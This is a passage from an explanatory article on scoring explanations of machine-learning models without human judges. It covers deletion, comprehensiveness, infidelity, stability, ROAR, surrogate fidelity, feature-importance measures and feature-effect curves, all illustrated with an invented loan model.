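| 1 | a, b, c | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
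| 1 | c, b, a | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.77** |

The second explainer now scores higher, although the model, the input and both explanations are the same as before. This result makes sense if the baseline is a case in which a is also 1, because a then accounts for none of the difference in output. But an explainer that correctly measured contributions from zero gets a bad score because the evaluator used a different baseline.

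With tabular data, evaluators commonly use a feature's average as its baseline value. Akhavan Rahnama notes that a feature whose value is average then appears to have no importance, however heavily the model weights it. For example, debt would appear to have no importance for an applicant whose debts are exactly average.

Images have no obvious neutral value. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant grey for deletion, because a good classifier can often work out what was in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because on a plain background an oval patch of restored pixels might have looked like a balloon to the classifier. These choices are sensible, but others are possible. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) reports that changing the baseline image altered the areas so much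 that it was hard to compare explainers reliably. Changing the baseline also changed RISE's own explanations, since RISE works by hiding parts of the image.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, used two related scores for text classifiers. They apply to a rationale, which is the set of words that an explanation picks out as important. With f standing for the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, the scores are:

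- comprehensiveness = f(whole text) − f(text without the rationale)
- sufficiency = f(whole text) − f(rationale alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because the model lost confidence when the rationale's words were removed. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, which means the model stayed confident when it had only those words. If an explainer gives every word a number, the evaluator takes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn as the rationale and averages the results. In the three-feature example with baseline values of zero, a rationale of a alone has a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.4. A rationale of c alone scores 0.1 and 0.9, which is worse on both.

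The raw scores mean little by themselves because some models become less confident whichever words are removed, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings of the words. LIME clearly found words that mattered to a classifier of film reviews. Its comprehensiveness was 0.187, against 0.058 for random rankings, and its sufficiency was 0.093, against 0.330.

On the same reviews, DeYoung and colleagues tested explanations made from attention weights, the numbers that control how much each word counts when a network combines them. Attention weights matched the words marked by human annotators more closely than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect match), but their comprehensiveness was lower than LIME's, at 0.129. An evaluator who scored only the match with human annotations would have preferred the explanations that were more plausible but, by this measure of comprehensiveness,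 less faithful.

### Infidelity

The deletion score depends only on the order of the features. If an explainer tripled all the woman's attributions, so that her debts seemed to add 33 percentage points instead of 11, its deletion score would not change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) proposed a score that also tests the size of the attributions in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. They assumed that a faithful attribution predicts how much the output changes when the input changes.

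The evaluator draws a random change I and subtracts it from the input x. Multiplying each feature's attribution φ by the change in that feature, and adding up the results, gives the predicted drop in the output. The evaluator compares this with the actual drop, squares the difference, and averages over many random changes:

infidelity = average of [(φ₁I₁ + φ₂I₂ + …) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Lower scores are better. The attributions in this formula must measure the change in output per unit of each feature. SHAP attributions measure a total contribution, so an evaluator has to convert them first.

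The table shows the scores of three attributions for the invented model, with baseline values of zero. The rationale is the top-ranked feature. For infidelity, the random change sets one feature to zero, with each feature equally likely to be chosen.

| Attributions for a, b, c | Deletion (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher) | Sufficiency (lower) | Infidelity (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
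| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (the true weights) | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1.8, 0.9, 0.3 (tripled) | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 (reversed) | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.17 |

The tripled attributions do as well as the true ones on the deletion score, and much better than the reversed ones, but they do worst of the three on infidelity. They would suit a loan officer who only wants to know which feature mattered most. For an applicant who wants to know how much her debts counted, a score that penalises the tripling, as infidelity does, would be more useful.

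Infidelity also depends on which changes the evaluator makes to the input. Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known explainers are each optimal for some choice of changes. The gradient, which is the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature, is optimal for tiny changes to one feature at a time. Occlusion, which records the effect of hiding each feature, is optimal when the changes remove one whole feature at a time. The Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, is optimal when the changes remove groups of features with a particular weighting. An evaluator can therefore decide in advance which explainer will win by choosing the changes. Good results are also weaker evidence when an explainer works much like the test. For example, RISE hides random parts of an image and records the model's output, so one would expect it to do well on deletion and insertion.

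### Stability and the model-randomisation test

Stability scores rest on the assumption that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest distance between the explanation of x and the explanation of any input y that lies within a small distance r of x:

max-sensitivity = maximum of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here Φ(x) is the list of attributions for x. In practice, the evaluator samples many slightly altered inputs, explains each one and takes the largest distance. If the woman's debts rose from 45 to 45.1 per cent of her income, for example, and the attribution for debt fell from 11 points to 4 while her estimated risk stayed at 31 per cent, most people would distrust the explainer. One practical reason, given by Subhash and colleagues, is that people tend to apply an explanation to similar-looking cases and can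 make wrong decisions if it does not hold there. Someone could also alter an input imperceptibly so that an unstable explainer gives the explanation they want others to see.

An explainer that gave every applicant the same attributions would be useless, yet it would have a perfect max-sensitivity score of zero. Yeh and colleagues therefore aim to improve stability only if infidelity does not get worse. They averaged explanations over nearby inputs, which improved both scores in most cases.

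The model-randomisation test keeps the input the same and alters the model. Adebayo and others, who proposed it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), replaced a neural network's weights with random numbers, explained the same input again and compared the two explanations. They randomised the layers either cumulatively or one at a time with the others left intact. The assumption is that the explanation should change substantially, because the network has lost some or all of what it learned in training. Akhavan Rahnama reports that explainers often produced similar explanations for the original and randomised networks. Such explanations can give a user little information about what the network has learned.

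Passing the randomisation test is weaker evidence than failing it. An explainer that produced random numbers would pass, because its explanations always change, but it would fail a stability test. The explainer that gives everyone the same attributions would pass the stability test but fail the randomisation test. Running both tests rules out both kinds of explainer, but an explainer could pass both and still not be faithful.

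Akhavan Rahnama objects that a randomised network may still make meaningful predictions, so its explanations need not change much. He cites research in which networks learned useful information from data with corrupted labels. But those networks had been trained, unlike a network whose weights are all random. The objection is stronger when the evaluator randomises one layer and the others keep their trained weights.

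### Planted answers

Some researchers get around the lack of a correct explanation by creating one. They write a rule, use it to generate artificial data, train a model on the data, and check whether the explainer's attributions match the rule. This assumes that the model has learned the rule in the form they wrote it.

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, generated 24 datasets with two features each. In half of them, the correct label follows the "exclusive or" rule: it is "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds. Both features are equally necessary, so the planted answer without noise is an importance of 0.5 for each. They also measured how much the trained models relied on each feature, using the importance score that decision trees provide. On one of these datasets, a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision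 trees, reached 85 per cent accuracy with an importance of 0.69 for the first feature and 0.31 for the second. When scored against the planted answer, an explainer that correctly reported this imbalance would do worse than one that wrongly reported equal importance.

A model can classify every case correctly without using the features as planned. In the other datasets, the first feature alone determines the label, but the second may be correlated with the first. With a correlation of 0.9 and no noise, a single decision tree and a random forest both classified every case correctly. The tree relied entirely on the first feature, while the forest had importances of 0.61 and 0.39. The planted answer, which also counts the second feature's indirect influence, was 1 and 0.9, or 0.53 and 0.47 when scaled to add up to 1. A faithful explanation of the tree would look badly wrong compared with the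 planted answer. Ayad and colleagues report that every type of explainer except local surrogates overestimated the first feature relative to the second. Some of this apparent error may come from the forests, which also relied more on the first feature in most of the datasets.

### Unnatural inputs and the blame problem

In a deletion test, the evaluator gives the model inputs unlike any it saw in training. If the evaluator sets an applicant's income to zero but keeps her ten years in the same job, or covers half a photograph with grey, the model's output may be arbitrary. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, describe how an explainer could exploit this by ranking highest the features whose removal makes the input look least natural. The damage to the input would make the model's confidence drop sharply, and the explainer would get an excellent deletion score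 without having found what the model relied on.

Correlated features can cause the opposite error. Suppose the bank's model relies on debts, but monthly repayments carry much the same information. The model's estimate may stay the same after the evaluator deletes the debts, because the model can use the repayments instead. A good explanation that ranks debts first then gets a bad score.

Akhavan Rahnama uses the term "blame problem" for the general difficulty that an evaluator cannot tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault when an explanation scores badly. In his example, LIME explains a network's prediction for a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, and correctly gives high importance to the bird's body. The evaluator covers the body, the network still predicts a bird, and LIME gets a bad score. Akhavan Rahnama argues that the network is to blame because its answer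 is unreliable. But his example assumes that LIME was right. The test would give the same result if the network had recognised the bird by its background, in which case LIME would be wrong and the bad score fair.

The problem also affects stability scores. Suppose the bank's model raises its estimate from 19 to 31 per cent as soon as an applicant's debts pass 45 per cent of her income. Explanations for applicants just below and just above that point should differ sharply, because the model treats them differently. A faithful explainer would get a bad stability score, even though the jump comes from the model and not the explainer.

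One of several proposed remedies is to remove the features from the training data too and retrain the model, so that it learns to handle inputs without them. But as Akhavan Rahnama points out, the evaluator is then testing a different model from the one that refused the applicant.

Another remedy, in-distribution replacement, is to fill the gap with something realistic. For a photograph, a generative model could paint a plausible background where the bird was. But a realistic filler can put back the information that the evaluator meant to remove. If a program replaces the woman's debts with the typical debts of someone with her income and repayments, the new figure will be close to the old one, and the model's estimate will barely change. The score then measures what the debts add to the other features, but the model may rely on the debts much more than that. The score also depends on how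 well the program generates the filler.

DeYoung and colleagues compared explainers with random rankings. This comparison shows how much confidence a model loses simply because its input is damaged. The control is imperfect because random deletions leave small holes all over an image or text, whereas an explainer often selects a whole region or phrase. The two kinds of damage may affect the model differently.

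Akhavan Rahnama prefers to test explainers on transparent models, whose workings people can read directly. In logistic regression, for example, the predicted log-odds are the sum of a constant and each feature's weight multiplied by its value. The evaluator can compare an explainer's attributions with these products. A mismatch cannot be the model's fault, because the correct answer comes from the model itself. Some earlier evaluations used the weights alone as the correct answer, but Akhavan Rahnama objects that weights are the same for every decision and so describe the whole model, not a particular decision.

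Even this answer depends on a baseline. Multiplying weight by value measures each contribution from zero, whereas SHAP measures it from the average. In the three-feature model, suppose a is 0.5 on average. For an input with a = 1, SHAP would give a contribution of 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3, while the answer key would list 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Both figures are correct, but an evaluator who compared them would give SHAP a lower score.

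The evaluator also has to choose how to measure the match. If the correct scores for three features are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an explainer that gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 puts the features in the right order. Another that gives 0.60, 0.19 and 0.21 swaps the last two, but its scores are closer to the correct ones (a distance of 0.16 against 0.25). Akhavan Rahnama suggests comparing ranks for tabular data, because users usually see the features in a list sorted by importance, though he considers the question open.

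The largest limitation of testing explainers on transparent models is that people do not need explainers for those models. An explainer that fails on logistic regression has a serious fault, but one that succeeds may still fail on a large neural network, where features interact in ways that a weighted sum cannot represent.

### How far the scores agree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency always rank explanations the same way for a model that simply adds up its features, provided the baseline values stay the same, because removing a rationale lowers the output by exactly as much as the rationale adds by itself. When features interact, the two measures can conflict. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 if an applicant has high debts, several missed payments or both, and adds 0.1 for a short time in the job. An applicant with all three problems gets 1.0. One explanation names her debts and another names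 her short time in the job. Removing her debts leaves the output at 1.0, while removing her short time in the job lowers it to 0.9, so the second explanation scores better on comprehensiveness. The first scores better on sufficiency, because her debts alone give 0.9 and her short time in the job alone gives 0.1.

With her debts removed, the missed payments still keep the output at 1.0, so the first explanation has a comprehensiveness of 0. Removing the short time in the job lowers the output to 0.9, so the second explanation has a better comprehensiveness, 0.1. But the first explanation is much better on sufficiency, where a lower score is better. The debts alone give an output of 0.9, for a sufficiency of 0.1, while the short time in the job alone gives an output of 0.1, for a sufficiency of 0.9.

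DeYoung and colleagues scored LIME, gradients and attention weights on seven text datasets, using language models from 2019. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six of the datasets, and on the seventh one of the other two explainers was best on both. But on five datasets, gradients came second on comprehensiveness while attention weights came second on sufficiency. The two scores may therefore give the same answer when one explainer is clearly ahead and conflicting answers when the choice is closer.

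Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can contradict each other. They also cite Tomsett and others, who applied reliability tests from psychology to scores for image explanations and found that the scores did not measure the same notion of fidelity.

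Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not mainly measurement errors. An explanation that names the applicant's debts could mean that the model would have decided differently without them, or that the debts were enough to produce the decision. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency the second, and in the example only the second is true. An attribution can likewise be offered as a prediction of the size of a change or only as a ranking of the features. If they are right, averaging several scores does not measure faithfulness more accurately, because the scores test different claims. An evaluator would first have to decide what the explanation means.

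Lenders in the United States must send people they refuse a notice stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and naming the factors with the largest Shapley contributions. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the unnamed factors would lower the score by 4 points. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

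A test that removed one factor at a time would rank the two unnamed factors first. But it would fail in the earlier example, where debts or missed payments alone were enough for a high output, because removing either one would not change the output. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how a notice should treat factors that work together. For the reference profile, they favour someone who only just qualified, since the notice explains why the applicant fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature, although their procedure also permits one close to the threshold.

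Some scores test for properties that the explanation method doesn't guarantee. *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2022) proposes a score called truthfulness, which uses only the sign of each attribution. The evaluator alters a feature and checks whether the output moves in the direction a user would expect. In the paper's example, a loan applicant has a score of 70 and needs at least 75. She replaces her co-applicant, who earns $1,000, with one who earns $1,200. She expects her score to rise slightly, but it stays at 70, so she concludes that the explanation was untruthful. Mollas and colleagues acknowledge that a SHAP attribution does not imply that more income will raise the score, but they use the test because users read attributions that way. A bad result may therefore show that the explanation misleads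 people, even if it is faithful in the sense its designers intended.

### Toolkits and reporting

Software such as Quantus, a toolkit for explanations of neural networks, and OpenXAI, an open benchmark, has made it easy to compute many scores at once. Akhavan Rahnama notes that most of the scores in both involve either removing features or testing stability, so they are open to the blame problem. OpenXAI also includes a comparison with the weights of logistic regression models. One of its removal scores perturbs only the most important features, and a larger change in the output is better. Another perturbs only the less important features, and a smaller change is better.

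When scores conflict, an evaluator cannot use a toolkit to decide which one to believe, and the scores' names are often little help. Subhash and colleagues found that different papers use "robustness", "stability" and even "fidelity" for the same thing. Gipiškis and Kurasova examined eleven surveys of evaluation published between 2021 and 2025, one of which had sorted 362 publications into 41 groups of similar measures. They found that researchers often introduced a score without stating which property it was meant to measure, and rarely acknowledged or interpreted disagreements between scores.

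They propose that every new score come with a one-page card stating its assumptions, its known failures, and how an explainer could score well without being faithful. Their sample card, for the deletion score, describes a "high" score as success, but under Petsiuk and colleagues' definition a faithful explanation has a low score.

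## How are explanations of a whole model scored without people?

Automated scores for explanations of single decisions rest on assumptions that can fail, but some explanations of a whole model are easier to check. The bank's surrogate tree gives a decision for every applicant, which an auditor can compare with the model's. Other global explanations don't give decisions. A list of feature importances shows how much each feature matters overall, and a feature-effect curve plots the model's average output against the value of one feature. These explanations need different tests, some of which measure patterns in the data more than the model's behaviour.

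### Surrogate trees and rule lists

*ReasonX* (2026) gives code for building a surrogate tree. The code trains a neural network, records the network's predicted class for each case, and fits a decision tree of depth 3 to those predictions instead of the true labels. Researchers can do the same with a rule list, a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case.

For a classifier, a surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which its output matches the model's. An auditor should measure it on held-out cases, which are cases not used to train the surrogate. Otherwise, a decision tree with enough branches could score 100 per cent by memorising the model's decisions.

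For a model that outputs a number, a common measure is R²:

R² = 1 − [sum of (model's output − surrogate's output)²] / [sum of (model's output − model's average output)²]

A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that gives every case the model's average output scores 0.

The bank's model estimates a risk, and the bank applies a 20 per cent cut-off to make its decision, so an auditor could compare the surrogate with the model on either estimates or decisions. The two measures can give different results. If the model estimates 19 per cent and the surrogate 21, the estimates are close but the decisions differ. If the model estimates 21 per cent and the surrogate 60, the decisions match, although the surrogate greatly overstates the risk.

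Researchers also use "fidelity" for other quantities. In *ExplainReduce* (2025), it is the average error between the two sets of outputs, so lower is better. Akhavan Rahnama describes it as the difference in accuracy between the surrogate and the model, which can hide disagreement. Suppose the model and the surrogate each predict repayment correctly for 900 of 1,000 borrowers. The difference in accuracy is zero, but if they are wrong about entirely different borrowers, they disagree about 200.

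A surrogate can also match a high percentage of the model's decisions without capturing how the model makes them. If the model accepts 80 per cent of applicants, a surrogate that accepts everyone has a fidelity of 80 per cent. *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) therefore included explainers that produced random rules and random importances as baselines. The comparison covered both local and global explainers and found higher fidelity for explanations based on features than for those based on rules.

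### How an average hides a group

In an invented example, an auditor compares the bank's surrogate tree with the model on 1,000 held-out applicants. The tree uses only debts and missed payments. The model also refuses everyone who has been in their job for less than six months, which applies to 60 of the applicants. Ten of them have high debts, so the tree refuses them too, but it accepts the other 50.

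| Time in current job | Applicants | Same decision | Surrogate fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months or more | 940 | 940 | 100% |
| Less than six months | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | **95%** |

The tree has a fidelity of 95 per cent, but it gives the wrong decision for five out of six people who recently changed jobs. Someone in this group who used the tree to decide whether to apply would usually be misled.

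*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) describes two measures of how fidelity differs between groups. The maximum fidelity gap from average is the largest difference between any group's fidelity and the average. Here it is 95 − 17 = 78 percentage points if the average covers all applicants. The mean fidelity gap is the average difference between groups, which here is 100 − 17 = 83 points.

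A surrogate can match the original model less accurately for some groups of people than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports tests of two kinds of global surrogate, a sparse decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The surrogates' accuracy in matching the original models differed from the average by 0 to 13.5 per cent. It differed between protected groups, such as those defined by sex or race, by 0.1 to 7.4 per cent.

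Keeping a surrogate simple can create these gaps. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the trade-off as minimising the surrogate's lack of fit plus its complexity multiplied by a penalty λ. Suppose complexity is the number of questions in the bank's tree. With two questions, the sum is 0.05 + 2λ. A third question, about time in the job, would remove every disagreement and give 0 + 3λ, so it is worth adding only if λ is below 0.05. With a higher penalty, the two-question tree scores better even though it fails the 60 applicants. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. Here, that would mean telling people who recently changed jobs not to rely on the tree.

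Some surrogates give the same output as the model on every input. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that an algorithm can convert any random forest or boosted ensemble of trees into a single tree with identical outputs, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) recounts. But even the smallest such tree may be too large to read. Vidal and Schiffer also proved that checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble on every input is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in all cases. Auditors of large ensembles therefore usually have to rely on a sample of inputs, which may contain few members of a small group. For example, a sample of 100 applicants would include about six who had recently changed jobs.

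A surrogate can also have high fidelity and still miss what makes the model accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured how closely linear surrogates reproduced the outputs of neural networks on synthetic and real data. Some surrogates had a high R² but lost the networks' advantage in predicting the true outcomes. In several cases, they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. This is a problem for an economist who wants to learn from the surrogate why people fail to repay loans, but it need not be one for an auditor of the bank's model, since a faithful surrogate should copy the model's mistakes.

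### Feature importance

A list of importances gives each feature one number for the whole model. Akhavan Rahnama describes a direct test of such a list: drop a feature from the entire dataset, retrain the model without it, and check whether the loss of accuracy equals the feature's stated importance. Researchers also use this drop-and-retrain procedure to produce importances in the first place:

drop-and-retrain importance = error of a new model trained without the feature − error of the original model

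Permutation importance avoids the retraining. The researcher shuffles one column of the data, so that each applicant gets another applicant's debts, for example, and runs the original model:

permutation importance = error of the original model after shuffling − its error before

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, point out that both procedures remove one feature at a time, so they can miss the importance of features that overlap. Their own method, SAGE, considers every possible group of features. It first measures a group's predictive power:

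predictive power of a group = error when giving everyone the model's average output − error when the model knows only the features in the group

SAGE simulates a model that has only some features by averaging the model's output over the values that the missing features tend to have, given the available ones. It then adds the features one by one and measures how much predictive power each adds. A feature's importance is the average amount it adds over all possible orders. This is the Shapley calculation that SHAP uses, applied to the model's accuracy instead of a single output. The importances add up to the predictive power of all the features together.

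An invented example shows how far the methods can differ. A model predicts a risk score from debts and monthly repayments, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Repayments are always proportional to debts, so the two scaled features are equal. The true score equals the scaled debts, and the model outputs the scaled debts and ignores repayments. The error is the average squared difference between the model's output and the true score.

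| Method | Importance of debts | Importance of repayments |
|---|---|---|
| Drop and retrain | 0 | 0 |
| Permutation | 2 | 0 |
| SAGE, as defined | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SAGE, with unknown values drawn from the whole dataset | 1 | 0 |

Drop-and-retrain gives debts an importance of zero, because a new model trained without them uses repayments instead and makes no errors. Shuffling the debts raises the error from 0 to 2. Giving everyone the average score would raise it only to 1, because shuffling adds wrong information as well as removing the right information. With SAGE, each feature adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, because the debts can be worked out from the repayments, so each gets an average of 0.5.

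Estimating which values are typical given the other features is difficult, so Covert and colleagues' practical algorithm draws unknown values from the whole dataset instead. The values drawn for debts then no longer depend on the repayments, and SAGE gives all the importance to the feature that the model uses. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that, with this shortcut, the results reflect the model's mechanism more than they otherwise would, and the information in each feature less.

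### Describing the model or the data

Covert and colleagues distinguish between how much predictive power a particular model gets from a group of features and how much the best possible model could get. Drop-and-retrain estimates something close to the second quantity, because every new model can make the best of the features that remain. Its results therefore describe the data and the training procedure. Zero is the right answer if the bank wants to know whether it could stop collecting information about debts. But it is badly wrong for a regulator asking whether the current model relies on debts, because the test has replaced that model with one that relies on repayments.

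Permutation importance describes the existing model but, like a deletion test, depends partly on how the model behaves on unnatural inputs. Shuffling debts creates applicants with large debts and tiny repayments, who do not exist in the data. One remedy is to shuffle debts only among applicants whose other features are similar. In the example, applicants who are similar in this way have the same debts, so shuffling would change nothing and the importance of debts would fall from 2 to 0.

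SAGE as originally defined mixes the two. It starts from the existing model, but a feature the model never uses can get credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) gives an example in which the outcome depends on only one of two features, which have a correlation of 0.6. For a model that has learned the true relationship, SAGE's formula gives the irrelevant feature 18 per cent of the total importance.

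Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that a feature should get zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. Otherwise, a scientist might pursue a false lead. They accept that measures with different aims may treat the remaining features differently. For example, the number of rooms and the floor area of a house give overlapping information about its price. Someone interested in what each feature contributes by itself might want to give both a lower importance because of this overlap, while someone interested in how useful each one is for prediction might not.

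Covert and colleagues' framework suggests another check on any list of importances. An auditor can add up the importances of a group of features, compare the sum with the group's measured predictive power, and repeat this for many groups. When features overlap, no list can match the measured power of every group. In the example, debts and repayments each have a predictive power of 1, and so does the pair, but two importances of 1 would add up to 2.

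### ROAR: retraining to test local explanations

Drop-and-retrain works for a global list because the list has the same features for everyone, so the researcher can delete a feature's whole column from the data. It does not work for attributions of single decisions, because the top features can differ from case to case. Debts may rank first for the woman the bank refused, and missed payments for the next applicant. The important pixels may be in the top left corner of one photograph and at the bottom of the next.

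*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) adapted the procedure to image classifiers with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image by their attributions, replaces a fixed share of the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the explainer found pixels that carried important information.

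The original network was 76.68 per cent accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the fall therefore came from the images being unlike those the original network was trained on, rather than from lost information, which is why Hooker and colleagues retrained.

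Three common gradient-based explainers did no better on this test than a random ranking of the pixels, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of an explanation, did far better than random.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR, like drop-and-retrain, evaluates a different network from the one explained. They argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. The argument is weaker when accuracy does not drop, because the new network may be using other pixels that contain the same information. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR indicates how well an explainer finds the key features of the dataset more than how well it finds the key features of a particular model.

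Removing different features from each input also creates new patterns. Suppose an explainer marks debts as important for everyone the bank refused and time in the job as important for everyone it accepted. If an evaluator replaces the marked values with averages, a new model trained on the changed data can learn to refuse anyone whose debts are exactly average. Its accuracy stays high, so even correct attributions get a bad score. Akhavan Rahnama argues for a similar reason that ROAR is no longer a controlled experiment.

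Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, improved the scores by blurring the attributions before ranking the pixels, even though blurring cannot add information about the network. One method of blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. The same methods improved scores on ROAD, a variant designed to fix some of ROAR's problems, in 78 and 76 comparisons.

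Blurring helps because it makes the removed pixels clump together. On photographs of birds, Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random, without using an explainer. New networks were 71 per cent accurate when the missing pixels were scattered, but 28 per cent accurate when they formed a rectangle. Some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore come from the shape of what they remove, because Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods appeared to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

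### Feature-effect curves

A feature-effect curve could show the bank how its model's risk estimates change as debts rise. The most common kind is the partial dependence curve. To compute one, an analyst sets every applicant's debts to 10 per cent of income, keeps their other features unchanged and averages the model's estimates. The analyst then repeats this at 20 per cent, 30 per cent and so on.

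Like permutation importance, this can create unnatural inputs. If debts and repayments are correlated, setting everyone's debts to 10 per cent creates fictional people who owe little but repay a lot each month, and the model's estimates for them may be arbitrary.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) introduced accumulated local effects (ALE), which avoid most of these combinations. The analyst divides the range of debts into intervals, such as 20 to 30 per cent of income. For the applicants in each interval, the analyst calculates how the estimate would change if their debts went from the bottom of the interval to the top, and averages the changes. The curve is the running total of these averages. If the average changes in the first three intervals are 1, 2 and 6 percentage points, the curve rises from 0 to 1, then to 3 and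 then to 9.

ALE compares each person with a slightly altered copy of the same person, so differences between people, such as how many payments they have missed, cancel out. Averaging the model's estimates for the people in each interval would be simpler, but it would mix up the effects of different features. People with large debts may also have missed more payments, so part of the rise would come from the missed payments.

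Apley compared partial dependence curves with accumulated local effects (ALE) curves using neural networks trained on 50 simulated datasets. Each dataset had two closely correlated features, and the true outcome was the first feature plus the square of the second. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. The networks predicted almost as well as the noise in the data allowed, so good predictions on realistic inputs do not guarantee a reliable partial dependence curve.

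Whether a curve is wrong depends on what it is supposed to describe. Apley's partial dependence curves were wrong about the relationship in the data, but they correctly averaged what the networks output, including for unrealistic inputs. Partial dependence and ALE curves can also differ when the model is perfect. If the output is the product of two features with averages of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, partial dependence gives a flat line for the first feature, x, while ALE gives the curve 0.45(x² − 1). The ALE curve bends because the slope of the output with respect to x equals the second feature, which averages 0.9x among cases with a given x. Apley considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful, because each feature's effect depends so strongly on the other feature that neither effect should be interpreted alone.

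Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, split the error of a curve, measured against the true effect in the data, into four parts:

- Model bias: models trained in this way tend to get the relationship wrong in the same direction.
- Model variance: a model trained on a different dataset would have produced a different curve.
- Estimation bias: the calculation systematically distorts the curve, for example because ALE has no data in some intervals.
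- Estimation variance: a different sample of applicants would have given a different curve for the same model.

The bank can estimate the last of these by recalculating the curve on several new samples. To estimate model variance, it would also have to train new models on new datasets. It cannot measure the total bias, because that requires the true effect, which researchers know only in simulations.

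Heiß and colleagues ran one simulation with 1,250 cases and two features that had a correlation of 0.9. They compared the first feature's partial dependence and ALE curves, each with its own true curve. For well-tuned boosted trees, the average squared error was 0.28 with partial dependence and 0.016 with ALE. For a well-tuned additive model that included interactions, the errors were 0.005 and 0.002. The additive model's form suited the true relationship, so it probably gave sensible outputs even for combinations of feature values that were missing from the data.

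Heiß and colleagues also compared curves calculated from training data with curves calculated from held-out data. Surrogate fidelity should be measured on held-out cases, but for these curves the sample size mattered more. Using only the held-out fifth of the cases raised the ALE error for the boosted trees from 0.016 to 0.047, and the partial dependence error from 0.28 to 0.30. They recommend using the training data, or averaging curves from several models, with each curve calculated on cases that weren't used to train its model.

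### Are global explanations easier to evaluate?

Akhavan Rahnama claims that local explanations are significantly harder to evaluate than global ones, because researchers can test global ones in two ways. They can test a list of feature importances by dropping whole columns from the data, which he considers an imperfect but controlled experiment. They can also test a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original, by its fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the original's.

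The claim is most convincing for surrogates. An auditor can compare the tree with the model on real applicants, without deleting or altering anything. The blame problem does not arise, because any mismatch is an error in the surrogate, even when the model's decision is wrong. A local surrogate such as LIME's also makes predictions, but only for inputs near the one it explains, so its score depends on how close to that input the test inputs must be.

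The advantage is smaller for the other forms. Dropping a column is a controlled experiment on the training procedure, but it does not show what the existing model relies on. Permutation importance and partial dependence keep the model but, like deletion tests, use unnatural inputs. Feature-effect curves can have errors that can be measured only in a simulation.

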